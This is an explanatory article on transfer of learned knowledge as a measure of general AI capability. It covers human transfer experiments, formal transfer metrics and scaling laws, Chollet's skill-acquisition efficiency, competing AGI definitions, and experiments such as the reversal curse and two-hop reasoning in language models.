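# Transfer of Learned Knowledge to Novel Tasks as a Measure of General AI Capability

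## What transfer is, and how it differs from automating a task

Transfer is a change in performance on one task that comes from having learned another. The task learned first is the source task, and the task used to test for transfer is the target task. Transfer can be positive, as when knowing Spanish makes Italian easier to learn. It can also be zero, or negative, as when habits from driving on the left cause mistakes in a country that drives on the right. Psychologists have studied transfer in people for more than a century, largely because schooling depends on it. Teachers expect a child who learns arithmetic at a desk to use it in a shop. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) adopted the term, and many now treat transfer as what separates a generally capable system from one trained to do a long list of jobs.

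Transfer is relevant to the debate over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system about as capable as people across the range of cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports that OpenAI described AGI as possibly here, or close, when it released its Astra model in September 2026. Musser adds that AGI arrived several years earlier by some older definitions. Part of the confusion comes from conflating a system's level of skill with its breadth of skill. Transfer concerns breadth, which varies separately from level. A pocket calculator outdoes any human at arithmetic and can do nothing else, while the first large language models were barely articulate but could attempt almost any subject.

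### Two systems with the same score

Suppose a firm wants software to enter its suppliers' invoices in the books. Developers train System A on 20,000 of the firm's past invoices, each paired with the entry a clerk made for it. System B has learned accounting, including what counts as an asset, why every transaction affects two accounts, and whether a cost belongs to this year or the next. It was not trained on any of this firm's paperwork. The firm tests both systems on 500 other invoices, and both get 97% of them right.

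The score does not show how either system produced its entries. System A may have learned that the total sits at the bottom right of the page and that anything from a certain supplier goes under stationery. These patterns nearly always hold on this firm's invoices, so following them produces the same entries as understanding the invoices would. The test invoices come from the same pile as the training invoices, so any procedure that works on that pile will score well, even if it does badly elsewhere.

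The two systems can be told apart only on cases where their procedures give different answers. If the stationery supplier sells the firm a large printer, System A files it under stationery, while System B records it as equipment, whose cost the firm should spread over several years. If the supplier sends a credit note that looks just like an invoice, System A records a debt when the firm is owed money. If both systems are given the ledger of an unfamiliar company, with its own account names and layout, and asked why it does not balance, System A has no procedure to apply, but System B can check whether each entry has a matching debit or credit.

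Building System A is narrow automation, which means building or training a machine to do one specified task. System A may well be the cheaper and more reliable purchase for the firm, but the next task will need another set of examples and another round of training. System A also generalises modestly, since it handles invoices that were not in its training data. Generalisation means handling cases that differ from those in training, and transfer is generalisation across tasks.

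System B could succeed on the ledger without transferring anything, because its developers might have trained it on thousands of ledgers. Showing transfer requires comparing a system that learned the source task with an otherwise similar one that did not. If System B solves 80% of the ledger problems and a similar system without the accounting training solves 30%, that training contributed the 50-point difference. Psychologists have been making comparisons of this kind since 1901.

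### What experiments on people found

Schools once taught Latin and mathematics partly on the theory that these subjects strengthened general faculties such as attention and reasoning. *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (Thorndike and Woodworth, 1901) tested whether practice at one task improves performance on others. Five people practised marking every word in a book that contained both *e* and *s* until they were considerably better at it. Before and after this practice, they took tests in which they marked words with other pairs of letters, misspelled words, and the letter A among 500 capitals. Eight other people took three of the tests twice with no practice in between, which showed how much a second attempt helps on its own.

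The skill carried over only in part. Accuracy rose most for the pairs *s–p* and *e–r*, each of which shares a letter with the practised pair, and only on pages laid out like the practice pages. In another experiment, one person spent about 250 minutes marking English verbs, cut the time needed by 30% and halved the errors. The same person was barely faster than before at marking other parts of speech, and errors rose from 15 to 50. Thorndike and Woodworth attributed what did carry over to "identical elements" that the two tasks shared, such as a letter to look for or a habit of eye movement. They called their experiments rough and warned against relying on any one person's record. The principle still underlies the usual distinction between near transfer, to a task much like the source task, and far transfer, to one that shares only abstract features with it.

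*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) tested directly for far transfer, using a puzzle about a doctor who must destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour also kill the healthy tissue on the way to it, and weaker rays harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some students had first read about a general who wants to send his army to a fortress. He cannot send the whole army down any one road because the roads are mined, so he sends small groups down many roads to arrive together. The two problems have the same structure but almost no surface detail in common.

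When the students could reread the story and knew that it might help, 76% gave a full or partial version of the converging solution, compared with 8% of those who had no story. Fewer students solved the problem when the experimenters didn't point to the story. In one experiment, students memorised it along with two irrelevant stories, supposedly as a test of recall. Of the 12 who were then told that one of the stories might be useful, 11 solved the problem, compared with 3 of the 15 who got no hint. Gick and Holyoak thought it likely that only one of those three had actually seen the connection. Both groups remembered the story equally well. Pedone et al. (2001) reported that, across this series of experiments, typically about 10% of people solved the problem with no story, about 30% did with a story and no hint, and roughly another 50% did after the hint.

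Reading a second such story helps people solve the tumour problem. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, found that people who described what two stories had in common often worked out the general principle while doing so, and that those who described it better were more likely to solve the problem. With only one story, even an explicit statement of the principle helped little. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, then tested how well the gain lasts after a delay and a change of setting.

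| What the students did first | Solved without a hint | Solved in total, with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised one story, with no irrelevant ones (Gick and Holyoak) | 43% | 76% |
| Read two stories and compared them (Catrambone and Holyoak) | 47% | 68% |
| Read two stories without comparing them | 16% | 74% |
| Compared two stories, then spent 30 minutes on an unrelated questionnaire | 11% | 71% |
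| Compared two stories, then returned a week later | 7% | 47% |

After half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire, unaided success fell back to about 10%, the rate among people who had read no story. Most participants could still apply the idea when told to, so their difficulty was noticing that it applied. In later experiments, Catrambone and Holyoak obtained unaided transfer after a week, but they needed three stories, detailed questions about each one and a slightly reworded problem. In tests of AI systems, a prompt that names the relevant method gives the same help as telling participants to apply the idea, and a system that succeeds only with such prompts depends on a user who already knows what to ask for.

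These results also show why "near" and "far" are too coarse. The tumour problem was equally remote from the stories in every row of the table, yet the share who solved it unaided ran from 7% to 47%. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn*, argued that a century of dispute about far transfer had made little progress because researchers were comparing unlike things. Of the nine dimensions they proposed, three describe what transfers: the kind of skill, the kind of change in performance that counts as success, and whether the person must recall the right knowledge or only apply it. The other six describe how the setting changes, in the field of knowledge, the physical place, the time elapsed, the purpose (such as schoolwork or a job), the social situation, and the form of the task (such as written or spoken). On this view, it is a mistake to give a single figure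 for the size of far transfer, because it averages studies that differ on several dimensions.

### Does training make people more capable in general?

Researchers have also studied whether practising a demanding skill improves mental ability in general. Chess masters and expert musicians are, on average, more intelligent than the general population, and some researchers have concluded that chess or music lessons would raise children's abilities. *Does Far Transfer Exist* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) pooled studies of chess lessons, music lessons and working-memory training (exercises in holding information in mind while using it). The average benefits were small to moderate, but they were smaller in better-designed studies, such as those where the comparison group also did an engaging activity and so had equal reason to expect an improvement. A simpler explanation for the intelligence of chess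 masters is that able people learn most things faster, including chess. That would fit the general factor in human test scores, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation among many different tests.

The evidence for near transfer is stronger than the evidence for far transfer. In *Working memory training in typically developing children*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 2,375 children, Sala and Gobet found small to medium gains on memory tests, with larger gains on tests that more closely resembled the training. In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019) pooled meta-analyses of working-memory training, video games, music, chess and games that combine mental and physical exercise. After they corrected for placebo effects and publication bias, the average far-transfer effect was zero, regardless of the programme or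 the participants' age. Earlier studies had looked more promising partly because they were small. They typically had about 20 people per group, but a study would need around 175 per group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of realistic size.

Researchers still dispute whether music training transfers to other skills. Sala and Gobet (2020), in *Cognitive and academic benefits of music training with children*, reported no overall effect in the better-designed studies. *Near and far transfer: Is music special?* reanalysed the same data and found a significant benefit. It attributed the original result partly to inconsistent treatment of near-transfer measures, which Sala and Gobet had left out for one set of studies and kept for another.

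These trials test whether practice at one activity raises general ability, and it appears to do so very little or not at all. That is a narrower finding than Sala and colleagues' conclusion that the failure of trained skills to generalise is a constant of human cognition. An accountant who opens an unfamiliar ledger needs to apply the accounting she already knows, not raise her general ability. Gick and Holyoak tested something closer to this kind of transfer, and whether it succeeds depends heavily on the conditions.

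### People as a standard of comparison

Human transfer is therefore an uneven standard. Detterman (1993) took the most sceptical position, arguing that people rarely transfer anything and that transfer explains little about intelligence or education. He admitted that this sounds astounding, since the history of invention seems to consist of applying old principles to new situations. Other researchers hold that transfer is everywhere for those who know where to look. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* describes both camps, along with some researchers who would drop the concept. An AI system that fails to carry an idea from one field to another without a hint may be failing at something most university students also fail to do.

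However, people still learn most new jobs from few examples. A bookkeeper who changes employer gets a few days of explanation and perhaps a dozen sample entries, and doesn't need to see 20,000 invoices. The experiments do not contradict this, because a new job, unlike a memorised story about a general, shares many elements with earlier jobs and comes with colleagues who give hints all day. Training can also help someone learn a new task faster without making them better at it on the first morning, and a single before-and-after test will miss that benefit.

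Some AI researchers consider this ability to learn from little experience central to intelligence. François Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains on new tasks for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet, and should learn better than people do from far less reading. But people and machines are hard to compare. The bookkeeper's dozen entries come on top of some twenty years of language, schooling and daily life, and it is unclear how much of that experience to count.

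### How a language model gets its knowledge

Most of the AI systems at issue are large language models, which acquire knowledge in several stages. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next word in an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, after each error. Whether this training gives the model abilities beyond predicting words is a question about transfer. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues in Musser's article that predicting words well requires a great deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar, so a model that masters language gains an open-ended range of abilities. In 2023, he and Peter Norvig of Stanford declared that AGI had already arrived, on the grounds that the models of the time did things nobody had directly trained them to do.

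The next step is fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as well-answered questions or one firm's invoices. A company that wanted System A today could well start from a pretrained model. The finished product's skill with invoices would then come partly from the general training and partly from the fine-tuning, which blurs the contrast between the two systems. Developers also use reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts a problem many times and a program rewards the attempts it can confirm as correct. This suits computer code, mathematics and checking whether a ledger balances, but is less suited to judging whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its business, where success would depend on what the model carries over from its training on other tasks.

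After training, a model can still learn from what the user supplies. A user who pastes in the firm's list of accounts and three sample entries will often get a fourth in the same style. This in-context learning doesn't change the model's weights, so the knowledge is gone once the text is no longer in the model's input. Lasting improvement from experience after deployment is called continual learning, and the bookkeeper does it routinely. Part of a model's performance may also come from its harness, the software that manages its inputs, memory, tools and actions. A harness can store notes between sessions and can contain a good deal of its designers' own understanding of the task.

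### Why novelty is hard to establish

A training distribution is the range of cases the training examples come from and how often each kind occurs. For System A it is one firm's invoices, so another company's ledger clearly lies outside it. For a language model it includes much of the public internet, along with books, code and other material the developer bought or commissioned. Developers rarely publish a full list of this material, and there is too much of it for anyone to read.

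This creates a constant worry about contamination, which is the presence of test tasks, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A textbook accounting exercise may appear on dozens of websites with its solution, and a model that has memorized the solution will seem to understand the exercise. A search for identical wording catches the plainest cases but misses translations, paraphrases, and the same exercise with different figures. There is also no clear line between a close copy and a separate problem that calls for the same method. The tumour puzzle has been in print for more than eighty years, and psychologists have written about its solution many times, so a language model that answers it correctly today gives almost no evidence of reasoning by analogy.

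A company that knows which skill a well-known test measures can produce thousands of practice problems of the same type without copying any of its questions. A stricter definition of a novel task therefore requires that neither the system nor its developers have seen it before. Chollet calls success on such tasks developer-aware generalisation.

Gick and Holyoak knew what their students had just read, and they had a comparison group who had not read it. Someone testing a commercial model usually lacks both advantages. For accounting, the equivalent of the comparison group would be a second model, identical except that its training contained no accounting. For the largest models, that would mean repeating an extremely expensive training run.

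### Three questions for the evidence

Anyone who wants to use transfer to measure general capability must first find out how far learned knowledge reaches. Performance will probably fall further the less the target task resembles the source, as Thorndike and Woodworth found. The important questions are how steep this decline is and whether larger models or different training make it gentler.

Any comparison with people has to be like for like. Students who have had no hint are a low bar for a model, much lower than a trained bookkeeper with helpful colleagues. The comparison also depends on whether it measures how well a system does at its first attempt or how quickly it improves.

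If building a separate System A for every task were cheap enough, machines could take over a great deal of work with very little transfer between tasks. If it stays expensive, the pace of automation will depend on how much of what a system learns on earlier tasks carries over to new ones. Transfer also affects how to read common measures of progress. A model's time horizon, for example, is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. A horizon of many hours on programming problems is evidence of ability in accounting only to the extent that the underlying skill transfers.

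## Formal definitions and measures of transfer

System B scored 50 points higher than a similar system that had no accounting training. That one number is enough if neither system learns anything more. But most models go on to train on the target task, and what they learned earlier can raise their starting score, their speed of learning or their final score. These effects need separate measures because one can be large while another is zero.

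### Measures for one source task and one target task

Suppose developers train a model to sort ledger entries and test its accuracy as it works through labelled examples. A model with no earlier training in accounting starts at 5% and needs 1,000 examples to reach 80%. An otherwise identical model that has already learned accounting starts at 30% and needs only 200. The initial gain is 25 percentage points. The saving is 800 examples, which is also the effective data transferred, since the accounting training replaced 800 examples of the target task. If both models level off at 92%, the final gain is zero.

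*Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) describes five measures of transfer. Jumpstart is the initial gain in performance, asymptotic performance is the final level, and time to threshold is the training needed to reach a chosen score. Total reward is the reward a learner collects during training. The transfer ratio divides the extra reward that comes with transfer by the reward collected without it.

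All five measures have weaknesses. The jumpstart leaves out everything that happens once learning begins. The final level may take impractically long to reach, and total reward depends on how long training lasts. The time to threshold depends on the threshold chosen. In the ledger example, the saving is 800 examples at a pass mark of 80%, but it could be close to zero at 92%, where both models level off. The transfer ratio depends on how the task awards points. If a learner collects 1,000 points with transfer and 500 without, the ratio is 1.0. If the task's designers gave every learner a bonus of 500 points, the ratio would fall to 0.5, although neither learner had changed. Researchers also use the term "transfer ratio" inconsistently. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies it to the ratio of the two final levels.

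A measure of transfer can also count the examples used in source training. If the accounting course took 5,000 examples, the model that took it used 5,200 in all to reach 80%, while the other model used 1,000. If the course saved 800 examples on each task, it would reduce the total only if the model went on to learn at least seven such tasks. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) uses "strong transfer" for comparisons that count source training and "weak transfer" for those that leave it out. Most of the methods that Taylor and Stone reviewed did not count source training, even though they relied on a person to choose the source task.

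How much a method relies on a person also matters. Taylor and Stone divided transfer into choosing a relevant source task, working out how it relates to the target, and carrying the knowledge over. No method of the time could reliably do all three without human help. The students Gick and Holyoak tested had the most trouble with the first step.

Taylor and Stone warned that none of their measures allows fair comparison between fields. A 25-point gain in sorting ledger entries is not equivalent to a 25-point gain in a video game. Dividing a machine's gain by a human's gain doesn't solve the problem, because the choice of task can decide the result. People who are already good at the target task have little to gain from practice on the source task, so a machine that starts out poor and improves a lot will appear to transfer better than they do.

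### Transfer measured in units of data

Effective data transferred avoids some of these difficulties by expressing the benefit as a quantity of target-task data. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, looked for a formula that would predict it. Working at OpenAI, they trained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to predict Python code. Some models trained on Python from scratch. Others first pretrained on ordinary text, or on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages. For each pretrained model, the researchers worked out how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well from scratch. When Python data was scarce, the answer followed a power law:

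D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

Here D_T is the effective data transferred and D_F is the amount of Python used in fine-tuning, both measured in characters. N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), excluding those that encode vocabulary and word position.

| Pretraining data | k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half non-Python code | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

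With text pretraining, a model ten times larger gets about 2.4 times as much effective data. Increasing the fine-tuning data a hundredfold has about the same effect. Pretraining on other programming languages raises k roughly elevenfold, which fits the old finding that transfer is greater between similar tasks. Because β was the same for both kinds of pretraining, Hernandez and colleagues suggested that it depends on the model's design and the target task. They also suggested that α measures how close the source is to the target, with smaller values meaning closer.

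Pretraining helps most when the target data is scarcest. In one example, a model with 40 million parameters was fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, and pretraining was worth about 1,000 times that amount of data. The fitted equation gives a multiplier nearer 500, so it is only a rough guide to any single case. Each tenfold increase in fine-tuning data cuts the multiplier by a factor of six to seven. With a small, fixed amount of Python, models trained from scratch stopped improving as they grew, while pretrained models kept improving.

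Transfer turned negative when small pretrained models were fine-tuned on plenty of Python: they ended up worse than models of the same size trained from scratch, even with 10 or 100 times the data that should have been enough. Hernandez and colleagues called this "ossification". Their idea was that pretraining leaves the weights in a state that is hard to recover from. They didn't test whether better settings would fix it, and they thought large models might behave differently.

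The law is based on a single target, Python, and on models whose training settings came from earlier work on ordinary text. *The interplay between domain specialization and model size* (2025) criticises the study for not adjusting the learning rate (the size of each correction to the weights) to the amount of training data, a flaw that also affected the earlier scaling laws it built on. Later researchers have used or replaced the law more than they have tested it. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the idea of effective data to choose a mixture of fine-tuning examples, with a formula based on the amount of data from other fields. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) describes work by Lin and colleagues in which fine-tuning improves slowly at first and follows a power law only later. If that pattern is common, a single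 power law will be least accurate when there are very few examples, which is when transfer matters most.

Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, asked how much of the benefit would remain out of reach even with unlimited pretraining. He fitted this equation to a model with 2.8 billion parameters:

L = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

L is the model's prediction error on the target data, p is the amount of pretraining and f is the amount of fine-tuning data. E is the error that no amount of training can remove, and A, α and β are fitted constants, unrelated to those in the earlier law. As p grows, the pretraining term shrinks towards zero and leaves G, the transfer gap. When the gap is large, only more data from the target task will reduce the error much.

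Across five sets of target data, the gap was 0.17 for recent mathematics papers, 0.55 for the genome of a domestic cat, 0.60 for emails from the energy company Enron, 1.31 for a statistics textbook, and 2.57 for an encyclopaedia of an invented world. Barnett had expected a large gap for the genome, which has nothing to do with language. He attributed the small gap to the error that no training could remove, which was highest for the genome (2.68), meaning that the genome contained little for any model to learn. The gap is not a simple measure of how unfamiliar a subject is, since it was smaller for the mathematics papers than for the Enron emails, even though the emails were in the pretraining data and the papers were too recent to be. Barnett considered it premature to draw firm conclusions from these data about which jobs are hard to automate.

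### A limit on error in a new domain

The measures so far all require training or testing on the target task. Learning theory offers a limit on how badly a model can do there, based partly on information available beforehand. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered a classifier that learns from labelled examples in a source domain and must then work in a target domain with few labels or none. In its basic form, leaving out the corrections for estimating from limited samples, their bound is:

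ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The error of a predictor h on the target, ε_T(h), is at most ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ. The first term, ε_S(h), is the predictor's error on the source. The distance term, ½ d(S, T), is the largest difference between how often any two predictors of the kind under consideration disagree on the source and how often they disagree on the target. The last term, λ, is the error of the best joint predictor, the single predictor with the smallest sum of source and target errors, and equals that sum.

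If a classifier gets 3% of one firm's invoices wrong, the distance term is 10 percentage points, and λ is 4 points, it will get at most 17% of another firm's invoices wrong. The actual error rate may be much lower.

Developers can measure the source error and estimate the distance from unlabelled examples, but they can't calculate λ without labels from the target domain, which they lack. This is a serious gap because λ can be large even when the two domains look the same. For example, two firms might receive identical invoices but file them under different headings. The distance would be zero, but no single predictor could serve both firms. Tian (2024) gives a related bound with separate terms for changes in the inputs and in the correct answers, which makes the two problems easier to tell apart.

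The bound is also of little use for very flexible models. If some pair of predictors agrees on every source example and disagrees on every target example, the distance term reaches 100 points and the bound allows any target error. Large neural networks are flexible enough for this to be a problem. The bound is more useful for explaining why transfer fails than for predicting how well a language model will perform in a new job.

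### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, considered a system's ability to learn across a range of tasks, rather than single pairs of tasks. He argued that developers can produce skill at any one task by building in knowledge of it or by supplying enough training data. He imagined a program that stores the right response to every situation it has met and handles a new situation by looking up the nearest match. With unlimited data, this program could master any video game without understanding anything. His real example was OpenAI Five, which learned Dota 2 from 45,000 years of simulated play and beat top players. The system could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, ordinary players had found reliable ways to beat it.

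Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency therefore takes into account what the system started with, what it was taught and how new the task was. With small changes of notation, his formula is:

I = average over tasks T in scope of [ ω_T × θ_T × Σ_C Pr(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

The scope is the range of tasks that the system can learn and the evaluator considers worth learning. θ_T is the skill level that counts as success on task T, and ω_T is the value the evaluator puts on reaching it. C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training, and Pr(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that end in success, so a system that learns a task half the time gets less credit than one that always learns it.

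The other terms use algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. Chollet applies it to the shortest program that solves the task:

- **Priors (P)** are the share of that solution already contained in the system before training.
- **Experience (E)** is the relevant new information the system receives during training, again as a share of the solution. Material it has already absorbed doesn't count. If a fast learner masters a course in 10 steps and a slow learner needs 100, the fast learner's count stops at 10 and the slow learner's includes all 100.
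- **Generalisation difficulty (GD)** is the share of the solution still missing when one has both the initial system and the simplest program that does perfectly in training. (Chollet's verbal definition calls this the share "explained", but his formula gives the share left over.) If the simplest program that works in training also works in the test, the difficulty is zero.

Suppose the shortest solution to a bookkeeping task is 1,000 bits long. One system starts with 200 bits of it and receives another 300 in training, and its generalisation difficulty is 0.4. Its ratio is 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.3), or 0.8. Developers have built 700 bits into a second system, which receives 100 more in training. Its generalisation difficulty is only 0.1 because little is left to work out, so its ratio is 0.1 / (0.7 + 0.1), or about 0.13. Both systems reach the same skill, but the first scores about six times higher.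 Built-in knowledge lowers the score both by raising the priors and by making the task less new.

Chollet also described levels of generalisation in words. Local generalisation means handling new cases of a familiar task, such as unseen photographs of cats and dogs after training on many others. System A's work on invoices is at this level. Broad generalisation means handling a wide category of related tasks without further human help, including situations the designers could not have foreseen. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would qualify. Extreme generalisation, close to what psychologists call far transfer, means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019, Chollet thought that only humans, and possibly some other animals, had reached this level. He judged from the evidence that the deep learning models of the time were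 at the local level.

At each level, whether a system generalises depends on whose experience is counted. System-centric generalisation requires only that the situation be new to the system. If an engineer studies a type of puzzle and writes a program to solve it, the program may handle thousands of puzzles it has never processed, and so generalise in this sense. Developer-aware generalisation treats the engineer as part of the system, so solving these puzzles does not count, because the engineer had already worked out how to solve them.

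### Which parts of Chollet's definition can be computed?

No program can compute algorithmic complexity in every case. Researchers can compress a solution to find an upper limit on its complexity, but they generally can't show that no shorter version exists. Priors and experience are both defined as differences between complexities, so subtracting one upper limit from another doesn't measure them reliably. Chollet acknowledged that fully measuring prior knowledge would generally be impractical. He recommended comparing only systems with similar priors and asking which needs less experience to reach the same skill.

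| Term | Can evaluators compute it? | Practical substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Skill on a task | Yes, by testing | None needed |
| Scope, values and pass marks | They choose them | A published list of tasks and thresholds |
| Priors | No | A list of assumed knowledge, and systems that share it |
| Experience | No | The number of examples or hours of practice |
| Generalisation difficulty | No | Tasks that developers have not seen, graded by judgement |

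The substitutes work best for systems that start out knowing little. A pretrained language model has already been trained on much of what people have written, and its developers can't tell which parts are relevant to a given task. An evaluator could count pretraining as experience or treat the pretrained model as the initial system, and the choice changes the generalisation difficulty as well as the priors. Chollet's practical answer was the ARC benchmark, a set of puzzles that relies on knowledge almost everyone has and gives only a few examples of each task.

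### Competing definitions of general capability

Chollet offered his definition as a useful one among several valid ones. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) prefer to drop the concept of intelligence, arguing that it has no stable meaning and that puzzle benchmarks poorly predict which models people prefer or which do well at practical work. They define generality as a model's average performance over a distribution of tasks, E[f(t)], where f(t) is its score on task t and more common tasks carry more weight.

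This definition needs no theory of the mind, and evaluators can compute it from a sample of tasks, but the result depends heavily on the weights. A model that scores 90%, 80% and 40% on three tasks averages 70% with equal weights, but 84% if its best task gets four-fifths of the weight and the other two split the rest equally. Dhar and colleagues accept that an average can hide important differences between models, so they add a statistic from José Hernández-Orallo's work that measures how success falls as tasks get harder.

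The average also doesn't show how the model achieved its scores. Dhar and colleagues illustrate their view with engineers who design robots for handball, badminton and polo. One engineer aims for breadth, includes polo in the design from the beginning, and succeeds at all three sports. Another prepares only for handball and badminton and fails at polo. The example shows the value of preparing for more tasks, but not whether either robot could learn a sport its engineer had not considered.

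*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) returns the focus to learning but rejects generality as a goal. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue that people seem general only because they can't see what they are unable to do. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is the best human chess player but has no chance against an ordinary computer program. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

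Goldfeder and colleagues propose aiming for a system that can adapt to exceed humans at anything humans do, and also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. This is close to Chollet's definition, except that they object to the word "general" and to using people as the yardstick. They consider measuring speed more practical than using an endless list of tests, but speed has the same problems as time to threshold. Someone has to set the pass mark and decide whether to count earlier training, and Goldfeder and colleagues don't specify which tasks are useful enough to include.

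They also argue that with limited resources a specialist will beat a generalist, so different AI systems should fold proteins and fold laundry. Transfer still matters, because they favour systems that learn generic knowledge from unlabelled data and then specialise, and such systems will specialise quickly only if the generic knowledge transfers.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) compares a system's versatility and proficiency with those of a well-educated adult. It scores abilities such as reasoning and memory separately to produce a profile. Google DeepMind's cognitive framework of March 2026 also uses a profile of abilities. A profile shows a severe weakness that an average would hide, such as the inability of a system with wide knowledge to retain anything new. But scores on human tests may mean something different for machines. Psychologists assume that people haven't practised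 for an intelligence test, which may not be true of an AI model.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI economically, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Goldfeder and colleagues object that nobody could fully assess this, since the list of tasks keeps growing. The definition has the advantage of referring directly to what employers pay for, and it sets no conditions on how the systems learned to do the work.

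The same system can rate high under some of these definitions and low under others. Suppose a company builds 5,000 separate models like System A, each trained on a large set of examples from one occupation, and puts them behind a single interface that sends each request to the right model. Together they do most paid work better than people, without supervision. The product meets OpenAI's standard, and it has high generality in the sense of Dhar and colleagues if the distribution consists of today's jobs. When a new occupation appears, though, the company has to collect another 20,000 examples and train another model. Because the product is slow to adapt, it fails the test that Goldfeder and colleagues propose. It also scores very low on Chollet's measure, since each of its skills came from heavy training on a task the developers already knew.

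## Experiments that control what a model is taught

Researchers can avoid uncertainty about what a model has already seen by inventing the source task. For example, they might make up a company, decide which account it uses for each supplier, and train a model on documents that state these details. No earlier text mentions the company, so the researchers know everything the model has read about it. They can then ask the model for something the documents didn't include, such as a list of the suppliers assigned to a given account. For comparison, they ask a model without the extra training the same question, or calculate how often a random guess would be right.

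This design can establish cause. If only the model trained on the documents can answer, the documents must have made the difference. Researchers can also change one condition at a time, such as whether two facts appear in the same document. But the conditions are artificial. Retraining the largest models is too expensive, so researchers have mostly fine-tuned older or smaller ones, or trained very small ones from scratch. Their invented facts are often single sentences repeated in many wordings, whereas real facts appear in many different contexts in pretraining data. A failure in one of these experiments shows that a certain kind of training did not produce transfer in that model, but a current system might still succeed.

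### Facts learned in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested a very small step beyond the training data, which was reversing the order of a stated fact. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, on statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came before the description in 30 of these facts and after it in another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. The training data also included other facts in both orders, as a hint that such statements can be reversed.

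| Order in training | Correct when the question keeps that order | Correct when the question reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the question reversed the order of the training sentence, the model was no more likely to give the right name than a random one from the training data. Berglund and colleagues called this the reversal curse. They tried models of several sizes, a question-and-answer format and a much larger set of training examples, and none of these helped. The model had learned to continue from one phrase to another, and the order of the phrases was part of what it learned. Transfer failed even though the reversed question shares nearly all its words with the training sentence, an overlap that Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements might suggest would make transfer easy.

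The evidence from real facts is less certain, because the researchers did not know what was in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of the celebrities they asked about. When given the parent's name, it could name the child only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid personal questions, which would lower its score. However, Llama-1 base models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child. Allen-Zhu and Li found the same effect in models they trained from scratch on invented data, so it is not limited to fine-tuning.

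The way a model learns from text seems to be part of the cause of the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learns by predicting the next word, with GLM, which learns by filling in blanked-out passages. GLM scored about 80% on a reversed test where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues kept next-word prediction but trained on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed, leaving names and other chosen phrases intact. Their models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computing. This method supplies the missing direction during training, but the model still doesn't infer it from the original sentence, and developers have to know about a gap before they can fill it.

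### Combining two separately learned facts

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested whether language models can answer a question by combining two facts they learned separately. They made up 693 sets of facts, each stating who a character's spouse was and where the spouse was born. For 450 of these sets, the training data also included the combined question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with its answer. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts in training and were then tested on the combined question.

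They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on this material. All four models learned the separate facts almost perfectly, and did well on the combined questions when they could first write out the intermediate step (chain of thought). When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, despite having seen 450 worked examples of the same kind of question.

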